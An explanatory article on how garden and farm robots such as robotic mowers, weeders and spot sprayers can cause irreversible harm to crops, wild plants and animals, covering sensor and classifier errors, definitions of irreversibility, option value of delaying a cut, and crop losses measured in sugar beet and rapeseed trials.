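# Irreversible harm to plants and animals by garden and farm robots

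## Robots that mow, weed and spray

Garden and farm robots cut grass, hoe weeds and spray herbicide with little or no human steering. A robotic mower may cross a lawn where hedgehogs feed at night, and a weeding robot may move a blade within centimetres of the crop it should spare. A mistake can do irreversible harm, meaning a loss to a living thing that neither the robot, its owner nor natural recovery can undo. The mistakes a robot can make depend largely on how it detects what is in front of it and on the tool it carries.

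### Household machines and farm machines

Most garden robots that households buy are mowers. *Robotic mowing technology in turfgrass management* (McElroy, Magni and colleagues, 2025) traces the first concepts back nearly a century and the first attempt at a commercial product to the 1950s. Progress was held back by the difficulty of working out where the mower was and identifying what stood around it. Until 2023 most robotic mowers in the United States moved at random inside a boundary wire. The wire gives off a weak signal that marks a no-go zone, as Fortune (2022) explained, and the owner has to lay it along the edges of the lawn and around flower beds and trees before the first run. Satellite-guided models reached American buyers in 2023, and new companies began adding cameras and laser scanners in 2024. By 2026 wire-free mowers ranged from a small camera-guided Bosch for lawns of up to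 100 square metres, covered at its launch in T3's *Watch out, Segway*, to the four-wheel-drive A3 AWD Pro from the Chinese electronics maker Dreame (2026).

Household weeding robots are rarer. ASME's *A Robot to Weed Your Garden* describes Tertill, a solar-powered robot that roams a vegetable or flower bed from spring until winter and cuts small weeds with a spinning string. In January 2023, Dandy Technology unveiled a lawn robot that sprays broadleaf weeds individually. Farm Show's *Spraybot Keeps Lawns Weed Free* reports that its bursts can be as small as half a millilitre of herbicide.

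Farms buy two kinds of bigger equipment. Autonomous field weeders drive themselves, while tractor-mounted systems put the sensors and the tool on an implement and leave the driving to a person. The Danish FarmDroid FD20 is an autonomous machine that both sows and weeds. Its maker counted more than 500 units in use by September 2025, mostly in Europe, according to *FarmDroid FD20*, an entry in the technology database of the FAO, the UN food agency. In *Robotic Weeding*, a talk for crop advisers in North Dakota, Anderson (2026) gives the KULT iVision as an example of a tractor-mounted system. It is a hoe whose camera follows the crop row while hydraulics shift the blades sideways. Prices in the two markets hardly overlap.

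| Machine | Buyer | Main sensor | Tool | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch VISIMOW18V-100 | Household | Camera | Mower blades | From £392.75 | T3 |
| Dreame A3 AWD Pro | Household | Laser scanner and paired cameras | Mower blades | From $3,099.99 | Dreame |
| Aigen Element | Farm | Camera | Mechanical weeder | $50,000 plus $20,000 a year | Anderson |
| FarmDroid FD20 | Farm | Satellite positioning | Hoe | €75,000 to €97,000 | FAO |
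| Carbon Robotics G2 | Farm | Camera | Laser | $1 million to $1.7 million plus annual fees | Anderson |

Between crop rows, a weeder has room for a wide blade, and the rows guide the machine. Intra-row weeding, which removes weeds between the plants of one crop row, leaves almost no room, so a small error hits the crop. *A Review of Robotic Weeding Modalities for Site-Specific Weed Management* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) ranks intra-row weeding among the hardest jobs in mechanical weeding.

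### From sensor to blade

Gao and colleagues describe a weeding robot as a loop of perception, decision and execution. If we split perception into sensing and classifying, the loop has four steps: sense, classify, decide and act. A sprayer passing over a lettuce bed takes a photograph, labels each plant in it, picks the plants to treat, and opens a nozzle above them, then repeats the process for the next stretch of bed. Any one of these steps can fail even when the other three work perfectly.

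The crudest sensor is the bump sensor, a switch that closes when the robot's shell or bumper presses against something. The robot then stops or turns away. By then it has already hit the object, and a soft or low body may not press hard enough to close the switch. Dandy's sprayer relied on a bumper to detect fences and walls, which are not damaged by the contact.

Ordinary GPS can be metres out, so robots use real-time kinematic (RTK) satellite positioning, in which a fixed receiver at a known spot broadcasts corrections that reduce the error to centimetres or less. FarmDroid gives a figure of 8 millimetres in its entry for the trade fair Agritechnica. Its FD20 robot weeds using position alone, without a camera or image recognition. It records where it drops each seed and later hoes the ground where it dropped none, so it cannot mistake a lettuce for a weed by its looks. But its map contains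 only what it sowed and leaves out wildflowers that seeded themselves and animals that moved in after sowing.

Laser scanners (LiDAR) time the return of light pulses to measure the distance and three-dimensional shape of surrounding objects. Cameras record the colour and texture that software needs to tell one plant from another, but they depend on the lighting.

The newest household mowers combine several sensing methods. T3's *5 new robot lawnmowers from CES 2026* (2026), a round-up from the January electronics show, describes models with satellite positioning, laser mapping and "cameras that help spot toys, pets, and other obstacles". Dreame claims that its mower can identify and avoid more than 300 common garden objects, and that its cameras can detect people. T3 was reporting launch announcements, not trials. Dreame's announcement did not include a list of the objects or a miss rate,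 so a buyer could not tell from it whether they include hedgehogs or toads.

The classifier is usually a neural network, a long series of calculations with millions of adjustable numbers. To train it, people draw boxes around the plants in many photographs and label each box. A program then repeatedly adjusts the numbers to match the network's output to the labels as closely as it can. Given a new photograph, the trained network produces boxes, each with a class such as "weed" and a confidence score.

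Weed-detection networks learn from labelled images without being given a definition of a weed, and training reinforces any visual pattern that goes along with the label, including accidental ones. In *Weed Detection in Challenging Field Conditions*, Saleh, Hatano and Rahimi Azghadi (2025) trained networks on about 975 labelled images of Guinea grass growing in Australian sugarcane. Using a tool that highlights the parts of an image behind each output, they found that the networks responded to dark, sharp-edged shadows as if they were vegetation. The labels can also be wrong. Saleh and colleagues cite earlier work in which even trained agronomists mislabelled as many as 12 per cent of plants.

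A more general weakness is that weed detectors can perform much worse on images from collections they weren't trained on. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of YOLO-Based Weed Detection in Precision Agriculture* (Zdraveska, Spasev and colleagues, 2026) trained a recent detector separately on each of seven public collections of weed photographs, one of them from gardens. The detector was scored from 0 to 1 on a combination of how many weeds it found, how many of its finds were real, and how closely its boxes fitted them. The mean score was 0.603 on new images from the collection used for training and 0.148 on the other six collections. Training on all seven together improved the results on several of them, but the score on images from a robot in maize and bean fields was still 0.324. Because the score combines different kinds of error, the drop doesn't measure how many crops would be killed, but it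 does show that a good result in one field is weak evidence of how a detector will perform in another.

Developers seldom check whether a weed detector works in a new crop or field. According to *On the Transferability of Agricultural Weed Detection Under Cross-Field Distribution Shift* (2026), work on detecting weeds from drones has mostly tested detectors within a single crop and field. The same study, on cotton and soybean, found that retraining with as few as 25 labelled pictures from the new crop worked better than automatic adaptation methods that used no labels. A farm adviser could label 25 pictures, but a household that has just unpacked a robot probably won't, and its garden is almost certainly not in the manufacturer's training set.

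In the simplest systems, the robot compares its confidence score with an action threshold, the degree of certainty the designer requires before the robot cuts, sprays or drives on. It acts if the score is higher. The same photograph can therefore lead to a cut or to no action, depending on the threshold. More elaborate systems also draw a safety zone around each crop plant and plan the tool's path outside it.

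Robots also make errors when they act, mostly of timing, because they keep moving while the software works. In European trial data that Anderson presented, a camera-guided hoe ran between the rows at 8 kilometres an hour, while robots that also hoed within the row travelled at 1. A tenth of a second of uncorrected delay puts the tool 22 centimetres off at the higher speed and just under 3 at the lower. Gao and colleagues report that recent devices for weeding within the row were over 95 per cent accurate at low speed but injured more crop plants as they went faster.

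Weeding tools differ in how accurately they must locate a plant. A spot sprayer can divide the image into a grid, with one cell per nozzle, and spray a whole cell when it detects a weed there. Rough localisation is enough to hit the weed, but the spray may also hit a crop plant in the same cell. A laser needs millimetre accuracy. Mechanical intra-row weeders often look for the crop instead of the weed, because the first requirement is to keep the blade away from the crop's stem.

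### False positives and false negatives

Suppose a robot weeding a lettuce bed uses a classifier to detect weeds. A false positive labels a lettuce as a weed, and the robot kills the lettuce. A false negative labels a weed as a lettuce, and the weed keeps growing. Anderson similarly divides the results of bad treatment into crop damage and weed escapes, and includes under crop damage the harm a machine does by moving through the field, which can happen without a classifier.

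Whether an error is called a false positive or a false negative depends on what the software searches for. A mower's obstacle detector searches for things to avoid, so its dangerous error is a false negative, which means failing to detect an animal.

Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and false positives lower it. Recall is the share of real targets that the detector finds, and false negatives lower it. Zdraveska and colleagues tested the mid-sized version of the detector on the robot's pictures of maize and beans, where it had to find both crops and weeds. Even after training on pictures from the same collection, it reached a recall of 0.73 and a precision of 0.75, which means about one detection in four was wrong. On the garden collection, which has a single class, "weeds", both figures were around 0.95.

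Raising the action threshold generally increases precision but lowers recall. Saleh and colleagues treat recall as the critical measure for sprayers, because missed weeds survive. Gao and colleagues stress that a machine spraying individual plants has an extremely low tolerance for false positives, since each one can put herbicide on the crop. For a farmer, the right balance depends on how much a missed weed costs compared with a lost crop plant. For avoiding irreversible harm, the second view is stronger, because the robot can still treat a missed weed later, but nobody can revive a crop plant killed by herbicide.

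Advertised accuracy figures tend not to show how often a robot will mistake crops for weeds. In its launch announcement, carried in AgriTechTomorrow's *Lawn Care Revolution* (2023), Dandy claimed "95+% accuracy" in locating common broadleaf weeds. In a bed of 1,900 lettuces and 100 weeds, a hypothetical classifier that is right 95 per cent of the time about each would correctly identify 95 weeds but also mistake 95 lettuces for weeds. Half of the plants the robot struck would then be crop, and that share would rise as the number of weeds fell.

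### Working unwatched, round after round

These machines appeal to buyers because they work without supervision. Dreame sells its mower as "set-and-forget". FarmDroid advertises up to 24 hours of operation a day, all season. Solinftec, a Brazilian firm with more than 300 solar-powered spot sprayers on farms, designed them to "live in the field" and expects up to 60 to start refilling their own tanks, according to AgFunderNews' *Solinftec's self-refilling spray robots close the loop on 24:7 autonomy*. AgFunderNews' parent company has invested in Solinftec.

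A small robot has modest power and a narrow tool, so it compensates by going over the same ground repeatedly. The USGA, which governs golf in the United States, links robotic mowing to less weed flowering because the robots mow more often than conventional machines.

When a weeding robot makes frequent rounds, few weeds escape it, but its mistakes on crops add up. If it misses one weed in ten on each pass, then out of 1,000 weeds, 100 survive the first pass, 10 the second and 1 the third. If it also wrongly strikes a lettuce once in every 1,000 encounters, the expected loss from one pass over 100 lettuces is a tenth of a plant, which no owner would notice. After 60 daily passes, each lettuce has a survival chance of 0.999^60, or about 94 per cent, and the expected loss is nearly six plants. Large machines can cause such losses faster. Carbon Robotics' laser weeder can treat up to 600,000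 weeds an hour, according to Anderson, and if one shot in 10,000 struck a crop plant, it would hit 60 crop plants an hour.

This arithmetic assumes that the errors on each pass are independent, which is only partly true. A lettuce that looks like a weed will probably die on the first pass, and some weeds may survive every pass because they look like lettuce. But plants grow and shadows move, so the classifier can label a plant correctly in the morning and wrongly in the evening.

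A person who cuts down a lettuce with a hoe usually sees it and takes more care with the next. An unattended robot carries on with the same settings unless some part of the system checks the result. Anderson adds a final step, "Evaluate job quality!", after locating, aiming and activating, and asks of any field robot whether all of the operator's monitoring has been automated. If it has not, a fault that affects one plant in a thousand can continue for days before the owner notices gaps in the row.

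## What makes a harm irreversible

A definition of irreversible harm needs to make clear what was lost and who could put it right. An owner who loses a lettuce can replace it the same afternoon with a plant from a tray. Nobody can do the same for a hedgehog that a mower has killed, or for a rose that has stood by the door for thirty years. Most people would call those two losses irreversible but hesitate to say so of the lettuce, although it also died.

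Scientists seldom define "irreversible" explicitly. For *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) read 996 articles in full and found 91 that made substantive use of irreversibility or reversibility. About three quarters of the 91 gave no explicit definition. The review also found that some researchers use "irreversible" for a change that is final, while others mean only that a system will not recover within a certain period.

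The choice of period matters for plants because they regrow. Buhr and colleagues reproduce two definitions from the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. The older one compares the time a system needs to recover with the time the disturbance took. A mower cuts a blade of grass in a fraction of a second and the grass needs days to grow back, so under this definition nearly every mown lawn would be irreversibly changed. The newer one compares recovery time with "the time scale of interest", which leaves the user to choose a sensible period and state it.

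### What counts as undoing a loss

In the earlier definition of irreversible harm, "loss" means a lasting state, such as being dead or missing a leg. Undoing the loss means returning the same plant or animal to roughly the condition it would otherwise have been in, while it still has a good part of its life ahead. By this standard, mown grass recovers within days, but a lettuce that loses its leaves a week before harvest does not, even if the stump sprouts again.

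Whether a loss can be undone depends on who is there to undo it and what they can do, so *Irreversible Social Change* (Pols and Romijn, 2013) defines irreversibility relative to an affected party. A loss is irreversible for that party only if its effects are expected to last for the party's lifetime or longer, the party has no means of undoing them and cannot get any, and the party has reason to regard what was lost as having no substitute. One of the paper's examples is a 99-year land lease in Tanzania, which is irreversible for the farmers who lose the land but may not be for the country.

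Some reversible harms become irreversible when a robot works unattended. A gardener who pulls up a vegetable seedling by mistake can push it back into the soil and water it, and it will often live. An unattended robot that uproots the same seedling usually has no tool for replanting it, and the roots dry out before the owner comes home.

Every act is irreversible in the sense that nobody can go back and do otherwise. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) accepts this point in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. Even an afternoon of tennis uses up hours that never return, and any act becomes irreversible if we describe it narrowly enough. For example, nobody can change the fact that a mower crossed the lawn at ten past three on Tuesday, even if the trip did no harm.

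Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, answer that decisions still differ in whether people can repair their consequences. A manufacturer who makes too much in one production run cannot undo it, but can make less in the next and lose very little. A manufacturer who has built too large a factory is stuck with it. I think this answer is right, and it is why I define a loss as a lasting state. The trip across the lawn cannot be undone, but it is not a loss in this sense because it leaves nothing to repair.

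Somebody with unlimited time and resources might undo almost any harm, and Pols and Romijn warn that a definition under which nothing is irreversible would be as useless as one under which everything is. Whether harm by a garden robot is reversible therefore depends on the means its owner really has, including a vet or a nursery within reach.

### Severe, costly and delayed harm

A harm's permanence is separate from its severity. Sunstein points out that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, yet nobody takes special precautions against it. A designer who ranked harms by permanence alone would put a snapped seedling above a dog's broken leg that heals. If a mower blade cuts a dog deeply and the wound heals fully, the harm was severe but reversible. The pain counts towards the severity, even though it can't be undone. If the dog loses a toe, the harm is irreversible, even if the dog soon walks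 normally.

Cost is harder to separate from irreversibility. Sunstein suggests that reversibility may be a matter of degree, so it is more useful to ask how much reversing an effect would cost. Fisher and Krutilla likewise accept that the case for extra care is much the same when restoration is excessively expensive or slow as when it is impossible. If an owner can replace a sprayed lawn with new turf for €2,000, the loss is still expensive, and the new turf restores the lawn but not the individual grass plants that died.

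When a harm appears is separate from whether it lasts. Delayed harms are dangerous mainly because the chance to undo them can pass before anyone notices them. For example, a plant hit by a herbicide that travels through its tissues can look healthy for days after receiving a fatal dose, but someone who notices the spray at once may be able to rinse it off in time.

It can be hard to tell on the day whether a harm is irreversible. A crop seedling buried by a hoe may push through the soil and keep growing, or it may die because the soil is too deep. Field trials have measured how often machines bury and uproot seedlings, but a count made straight after the machine passes will include both plants that recover and plants that don't.

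The harm to the thirty-year-old rose could also be either reversible or irreversible. Many roses regrow from the base after a hard cut and flower again within a year or two, although an old plant is less certain to do so. But most garden roses are one variety grafted onto the roots of another. If the blade cuts below the graft, the new shoots belong to the rootstock, and the owner gets a different rose. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state, or when what can be done "is not enough". The owner might buy the same variety from a nursery and still feel that it was not enough, because the original came from a grandmother's garden.

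Destroying a nest can cause both reversible and irreversible harm. Birds can replace the structure, and many ground-nesting species will lay again if they lose their eggs early in the season, but the death of a chick under a hoe is permanent. For bumblebees, the harm depends on the time of year. A colony lives for one season and raises its new queens towards the end of it, so a mower that wrecks the nest in June may leave the colony with no descendants. The same damage in autumn, after the queens have left, does the colony little harm.

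### One plant, a crop, a population

When a robot kills a lettuce, it harms both the plant and the crop. The plant's death is irreversible, but the owner can restore the crop with an inexpensive replacement because the plants are interchangeable. That undoes the owner's loss, which is nearly all that anyone cares about when a lettuce dies.

Fisher and Krutilla make a similar distinction for wild species. They observe that society shows little concern about the death of one member as long as the population can still reproduce. Losing the last viable breeding pair is far more serious, because the genetic information needed to continue the species is lost too.

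Between those extremes, losses add up. Pols and Romijn describe how economists treat renewable resources with a "critical zone": a species can recover from losses until its numbers fall below a threshold, after which extinction is inevitable. On this view, the tenth hedgehog death in a neighbourhood may do more lasting damage than the first, even though each is equally final for the animal. A mower's owner cannot observe this cumulative effect, because hedgehogs use many gardens and the owner sees only one.

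A population can also disappear without the robot killing any of its members. If a mower cuts the flower spike off an orchid in a lawn, the plant may survive underground and flower again the next year, so the harm to the individual is reversible. But if the mower cuts the spikes every June before they set seed, no young orchids will replace the old ones when they die. If the species is rare and no other colony grows nearby, these repeated reversible harms can cause the permanent loss of the population.

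### Killing weeds is the job

Killing a weed is irreversible harm under the definition, but owners buy weeding robots to do it. A working laser weeder kills hundreds of thousands of weeds an hour. Irreversibility alone therefore doesn't make an act wrong. If it did, the best weeding robot would be one that was never used. Programmers face the same problem when they penalise a robot for making earlier states of the world unreachable, because the penalty is the same for a dead weed as for a dead lettuce.

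Pols and Romijn call an irreversible change a harm to a party only if that party has reason to consider some effect of it harmful. A weed has no reasons, so we could argue that it can't be harmed. The same argument would apply to a lettuce, though, and crop damage would then count only as harm to the farmer. Pols and Romijn also allow that an animal, a species or an ecosystem can suffer irreversible harm, provided we can say what flourishing would be for it and argue that it has value in itself.

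It seems better to define irreversible harm descriptively and make the moral judgment separately. Pols and Romijn use their definition to identify changes that need ethical attention, not to forbid them. They add that if something irreversible will happen whatever we do, irreversibility gives us no reason to prefer one option over another. This is often true of a weedy lettuce bed, since removing the weeds kills them and weeds left in place may smother the crop.

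The further step includes asking whether anyone intended the loss. A robot has no intentions in the ordinary sense, so the answer depends on whether the task, as the owner understands it, calls for the plant or animal to die. If a robot mistakes a lettuce for a weed and kills it, the death counts as unintended because the owner wanted the lettuce alive, even though the robot targeted that plant and may have logged a success.

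The deaths a weeding robot causes deliberately are mostly acceptable, because the owner's intention serves as a kind of authorisation. This differs from the view of many moral philosophers that killing on purpose is worse than causing a death as a side effect. But an owner's authority has limits. Someone who sends a robot to clear a neighbour's flower bed intends every death in it and is still in the wrong. Unintended deaths can also be foreseeable. An owner who runs a mower at night in a garden with hedgehogs doesn't aim to kill them, but knows the risk and could mow by day instead.

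Who bears the loss therefore also matters. Pols and Romijn distinguish the party that starts a change from the party it affects, and argue that the risk of a disaster needs particular attention when one party bears it and another benefits. A grower who loses lettuces to a hoe has accepted that risk in return for cheaper weeding. A neighbour whose beans die from drifting spray never agreed to the risk, but the grower can pay for the beans. A hedgehog harmed by a mower does not benefit from the short lawn, and nobody can compensate it for the harm.

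### Plants and animals that can suffer

Another difference between the hedgehog and the beans is that the hedgehog can suffer. Mammals and birds have nerves that detect injury and brains that process the signals, and when injured they guard the wound and avoid whatever hurt them. Plants also respond to damage, and some release chemicals that trigger defences in their neighbours. But they have no nerve cells or brain, so there is little reason to think a lettuce feels anything when it is cut. Whether insects can suffer is an open question, and experiments on bees have led more researchers to take it seriously. The uncertainty matters for weeding robots because they pass far more insects than hedgehogs.

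If an animal can suffer, what happens to it matters even when its species is thriving and no owner cares. Fisher and Krutilla's remark about the death of a single member of a species includes the exception "except by the individuals directly involved". They meant this as an aside in a comparison with investors who lose their capital, but it is the main point for a hedgehog, which is the individual involved. Another hedgehog moving into the garden may restore the population, but it doesn't help the first one.

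The way an animal dies also matters, unlike the way a weed dies. A mower causes the same irreversible loss whether it kills a toad instantly or leaves it to die over two days, but the slow death is much worse. Even a painless death takes away the rest of the animal's life. Philosophers disagree about how much that matters to an animal that makes no plans, but few would say it matters as little as the death of a lettuce.

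A plant can matter even though it feels nothing. The last orchid of a colony may matter more than many individual insects because its species is rare and people value it.

### The value of keeping an option open

Irreversibility also gives a robot a reason to wait, whether or not the plant or animal can suffer. A robot that spares a seedling today can still cut it in two weeks, but it can't undo a cut. When better information is on its way, being able to decide later has a value that economists can calculate.

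Two papers from 1974 established the argument. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a choice between preserving a redwood forest and opening it to logging. As Sunstein recounts it, they argued that when the authorities can't yet judge the costs and benefits, they should reduce the expected gain from logging to account for the options it destroys. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they aren't averse to risk.

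*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) restates the result in a model with two periods. In this model, the option value is the value of leaving the land alone in the first period if the planner will learn the true benefits before the second period, minus the value of doing so if the planner will learn nothing. It can't be negative, because the planner can always ignore what they learn.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a robot finds an unfamiliar seedling in a flower bed. There is an 80 per cent chance that it is a weed and a 20 per cent chance that it is a perennial the owner wants. Removing a weed is worth €5 to the owner now but only €4 in two weeks, because by then it will have taken some water and light from its neighbours. Losing the perennial costs €10. In two weeks the seedling will have grown leaves that identify it with certainty.

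| Decision | If it is a weed | If it is the perennial | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never cut | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Cut now | €5 | −€10 | €2.00 |
| Cut in two weeks without checking again | €4 | −€10 | €1.20 |
| Check again in two weeks, then decide | €4 | €0 | €3.20 |

A robot that only compared cutting now with never cutting would cut, since €2 is more than nothing. Checking again before deciding is worth €3.20, while cutting blindly later is worth €1.20. The difference of €2 is the option value in Fisher and Hanemann's terms, and it equals the expected loss that the second check prevents (a fifth of €10). Cutting now is worth only €0.80 more than cutting blindly later, which is less than the option value, so the robot should wait. The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* uses a slightly different measure, quasi-option value, which compares waiting with the best decision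 available today. Here it is €3.20 minus €2, or €1.20.

Now suppose that the wanted plant is a lettuce that the owner can replace for €1. Cutting now is then worth €3.80 on average and waiting is still worth €3.20, so the robot should cut now. The chance of a mistake is the same as before, but the owner can now replace the plant cheaply.

The argument for waiting depends on the robot learning something in the meantime. The OECD notes that delay has no benefit if it can't resolve the uncertainty. The same software looking at the same seedling in the same light an hour later will probably give the same answer. To learn more, the robot needs to let the plant grow, view it from another angle, or get a reply from the owner. Without new information, its best choice in the example is to cut now.

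Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. If a weed is left until it sheds its seed, new weeds may come up in the bed for years. In the example, cutting now becomes the better choice if two weeks' delay costs more than €2.50 per weed. Sunstein stresses that often both acting and not acting risk irreversible losses. He cites American appeals courts that generally favoured halting environmentally harmful projects but made an exception for a logging road, because halting it would have kept crews from removing diseased trees and let the infection spread. A robot that never touches a doubtful plant could likewise leave a blighted one to infect the rest of the row.

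Economists disagree about how general the result is. Fisher and Hanemann prove it for choices between doing nothing and acting in full. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later. The disagreement hardly matters for a blade, which either cuts the seedling or leaves it. It is less clear whether the result holds for a sprayer that can vary its dose.

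Money is the weakest part of the calculation for animals. An owner can put a fair price on a perennial, but a price for a hedgehog's injury would mostly reflect what the owner is willing to pay, and the hedgehog has no say in it. Sunstein holds that some losses differ in kind from a sum of money, although people still have to weigh them against other things and don't treat them as infinitely bad. The argument for waiting holds even without a price, because a mower that stops in front of an unclear shape in the grass leaves a strip uncut until the next day, which the owner can easily put right.

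## Crops destroyed by weeding robots

Most evidence on crops killed by weeding robots comes from sugar beet. Farmers sow beets singly, evenly spaced in straight rows, and the seedlings grow so slowly that weeds soon overtake them. This gives growers good reason to weed between the plants in each row, but the blade has to pass within a centimetre or two of a plant that has only a few leaves. Measured losses range from none to two beets in five, and two machines from the same maker have had losses near opposite ends of that range.

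### How trials count lost plants

A field trial usually divides a field into plots, leaves some of them unweeded, and compares the number of plants at the end. Gerhards, Risser and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of seven innovative robotic weeding systems and reference herbicide strategies*, calculated two figures from such counts:

Weed control efficacy (%) = 100 × (1 − w_t / w_u)

Crop stand loss (%) = 100 × (1 − L_t / L_u)

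Here w is the number of weeds per square metre, L is the number of crop plants per square metre, and t and u stand for treated and untreated plots. If the untreated plots have 40 weeds and 10 beets per square metre and the treated plots have 4 weeds and 9 beets, the efficacy is 90 per cent and the crop stand loss is 10 per cent. A machine that removed every plant would reach 100 per cent on both measures, so neither figure is very useful without the other.

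The second formula assumes that the untreated plots keep all their crop plants, which is not always true. In the 2022 rapeseed trial, weeds probably crowded out part of the crop in these plots. The sprayed plots ended with 20 rapeseed plants per square metre and the hoed plots with 17, both more than the untreated plots. The formula therefore shows no loss from hoeing, although the hoed plots had 15 per cent fewer plants than the sprayed ones. This bias makes the machine seem less harmful than it is, especially in the weediest fields.

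In later trials, Gerhards, Spaeth and colleagues counted the crop plants in the same plot shortly before and after weeding (*Sensor-based inter- and intra-row weed control methods*, 2025). This removes the effect of competition from weeds, but a count taken so soon after weeding cannot show which plants will recover.

### Seven systems in five experiments

The comparison by Gerhards and colleagues covered three experiments in sugar beet and two in winter rapeseed, all in south-western Germany in 2021 and 2022. Each treatment had four plots, placed at random within blocks, and every experiment included unweeded plots and plots sprayed all over with herbicide. Mechanical weeding began when the crop had two true leaves, the leaves that follow the seed leaves. The table gives the results that matter most for crop safety.

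| Treatment | How it avoids the crop | Weed control efficacy | Crop stand loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming Revolution W4, beet | Camera and neural network | 93% | 39.5% |
| FarmDroid FD20, rapeseed | Recorded seed positions | 90% | 31% |
| Conventional hoe and harrow, beet | Hoe follows the sowing lines; harrow spares nothing | 74% | 21.4% |
| KULT-Vision hoe, beet and rapeseed | Camera follows the row | 80% | 2.5% |
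| Herbicide over the whole plot, both crops | Chemicals that the crop tolerates | 83% | 2.2% |
| FarmDroid FD20, beet | Recorded seed positions | 94% | 0.9% |
| KULT-iSelect, beet | Camera and neural network | 93.5% | 0% |

The W4, an autonomous robot from the German firm Farming Revolution, had the largest loss of beets. It photographs the row from above in red and infrared light, and a neural network classifies each plant. Small rotary hoes then work between the beets, leaving an unhoed circle about 3 centimetres wide around each one. After three passes, its plots had 3.4 beets per square metre, compared with 5.6 in the untreated plots, a difference of about 22,000 beets per hectare. The robot controlled weeds as well as herbicide did.

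A frost and a small sample make the W4 result harder to interpret. The frost, between the 26th and 28th day after sowing, had already cut the beets in all plots from 10 to 5.6 per square metre when the robot made its first pass on day 30. The surviving beets may have been easier to uproot, or may have looked unlike the healthy seedlings in the training pictures. The sample covered 16 metres of row per treatment, from four one-metre counts in each of four plots. At these densities, that means about 40 beets without weeding and 24 after the robot. The difference was statistically significant, but the true loss could have been well above or below 39.5 per cent.

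Small losses are even less certain. In the 2022 beet trial at the same farm, 16 metres of row held about 80 beets, so a single plant shifts the result by more than a percentage point. One experiment recorded a crop stand loss of up to 8.8 per cent with herbicide, which involves no blade or classifier. A loss of 2 or 3 per cent in this study is therefore hard to distinguish from no loss.

The paper gives three different figures for the FarmDroid's loss in rapeseed. The results section gives 31 per cent for hoeing alone. The summary table gives 40.4 per cent and averages it with 0.9 per cent, evidently from the beet trial. The discussion gives 21 per cent, which matches that average. The abstract omits the loss and states that all treatments except the W4 and the conventional hoe with harrow stayed below 5 per cent, so someone who read only the abstract would conclude that the FarmDroid had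 done almost no harm. The 31 per cent is the safest figure to use because it appears beside the description of that experiment, but even 21 per cent is a large loss for one season.

Conventional hoes and harrows cannot recognise plants. A harrow drags tines across the whole plot, including the crop row, and relies on the crop having firmer roots than the weeds. Harrowing destroyed a fifth of the beets and still left a quarter of the weeds. A robot that destroys some crop plants may therefore still destroy fewer than the machine it replaces. In a single trial, the KULT-iSelect, a tractor-mounted hoe guided by a camera and a neural network, weeded within the row without measurable crop loss. It can also leave rare weeds standing.

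### Newer machines and other fields

Farming Revolution's later robot, the Farming GT, destroyed far fewer beets. Kimmel, Schumacher and colleagues tested it against five other systems in three neighbouring experiments in 2024 (*A comparative applied analysis of six robotic-assisted weeding systems in sugar beets*, 2025). Heavy rain after sowing had compacted the soil, about half the seeds never emerged, and the weeds were already large. Each hoeing machine made a single pass when the beets had four to six true leaves. A day later, a team estimated by eye the share of beets that each machine had buried, uprooted or left with damaged leaves.

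The Farming GT uprooted 5.5 per cent of the beets, the highest figure in the trial, and the researchers counted these plants as dead. With half of 106,000 seeds per hectare surviving to that point, this would mean nearly 3,000 beets per hectare. The robot buried only 4 per cent, probably because it moved at just half a kilometre an hour. Finger weeders, which stir the soil around every plant in the row with rotating fingers, buried 33 per cent. Most of the buried beets recovered, so the 5.5 per cent uprooted is more serious as irreversible harm than the 33 per cent buried, and adding uprooted and buried beets together would hide this difference.

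Kimmel and colleagues take the fall in losses since the earlier trials as a sign of technical progress. But their figure isn't directly comparable with the W4's, because the W4 made three passes and started on younger plants. A robot that uprooted 5.5 per cent of the remaining beets on each of three passes would destroy about 16 per cent in all, which is still much less than 39.5 per cent but no longer looks negligible.

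A trial on the farm where the W4 had done so badly gives better evidence of progress. Abram reports in *Are alternative weed control techniques viable for beet?* that the sugar company Südzucker tested three autonomous robots there in 2023. The Farming GT hoed within the row four times, removed 97 per cent of the weeds and left about as many beets as in the untreated plots, which had 10.8 per square metre. The FarmDroid plots had a similar crop density. The third robot, Strube's BlueBob, left 9.4 beets per square metre, a crop stand loss of 13 per cent by the formula above. A conventional hoe also worked the BlueBob plots, so the robot may not have caused all of that loss, and Abram does not report whether the difference could be due to chance.

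Other trials from 2022 and 2023 gave conflicting results on how safe camera-controlled hoeing is for crops. Across six experiments in beet, maize and sunflower, Gerhards, Spaeth and colleagues measured an average crop loss of 1.2 per cent for a hoe that used a camera to steer its blades within the row. This was the highest average of any treatment they tested, and each plot got only one pass. *Comparing a camera-AI-controlled inter- and intrarow weeding system* (2025), a conference paper on two seasons of sugar beet, reports average crop damage of 25 per cent for an AI weeder that controlled nearly 90 per cent of the weeds in the row. A hoe that only followed the rows damaged at most 6 per cent of the crop. The damaged plants may include some that survived.

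Spraying robots have produced lower figures, but these count crop plants sprayed by mistake rather than plants destroyed. BonnBot-I, a research robot at the University of Bonn, moves four nozzles sideways over the bed and sprays spots 5 centimetres wide. In *BonnBot-I Plus*, Ahmadi, Halstead and colleagues (2024) tested it on nearly 100 square metres of beet fields where it had not worked before. It wrongly treated 23 crop plants, or 4 per cent of those it visited. The team judged this using video from a camera at the back of the robot, which shows where the spray landed but not whether the beet died.

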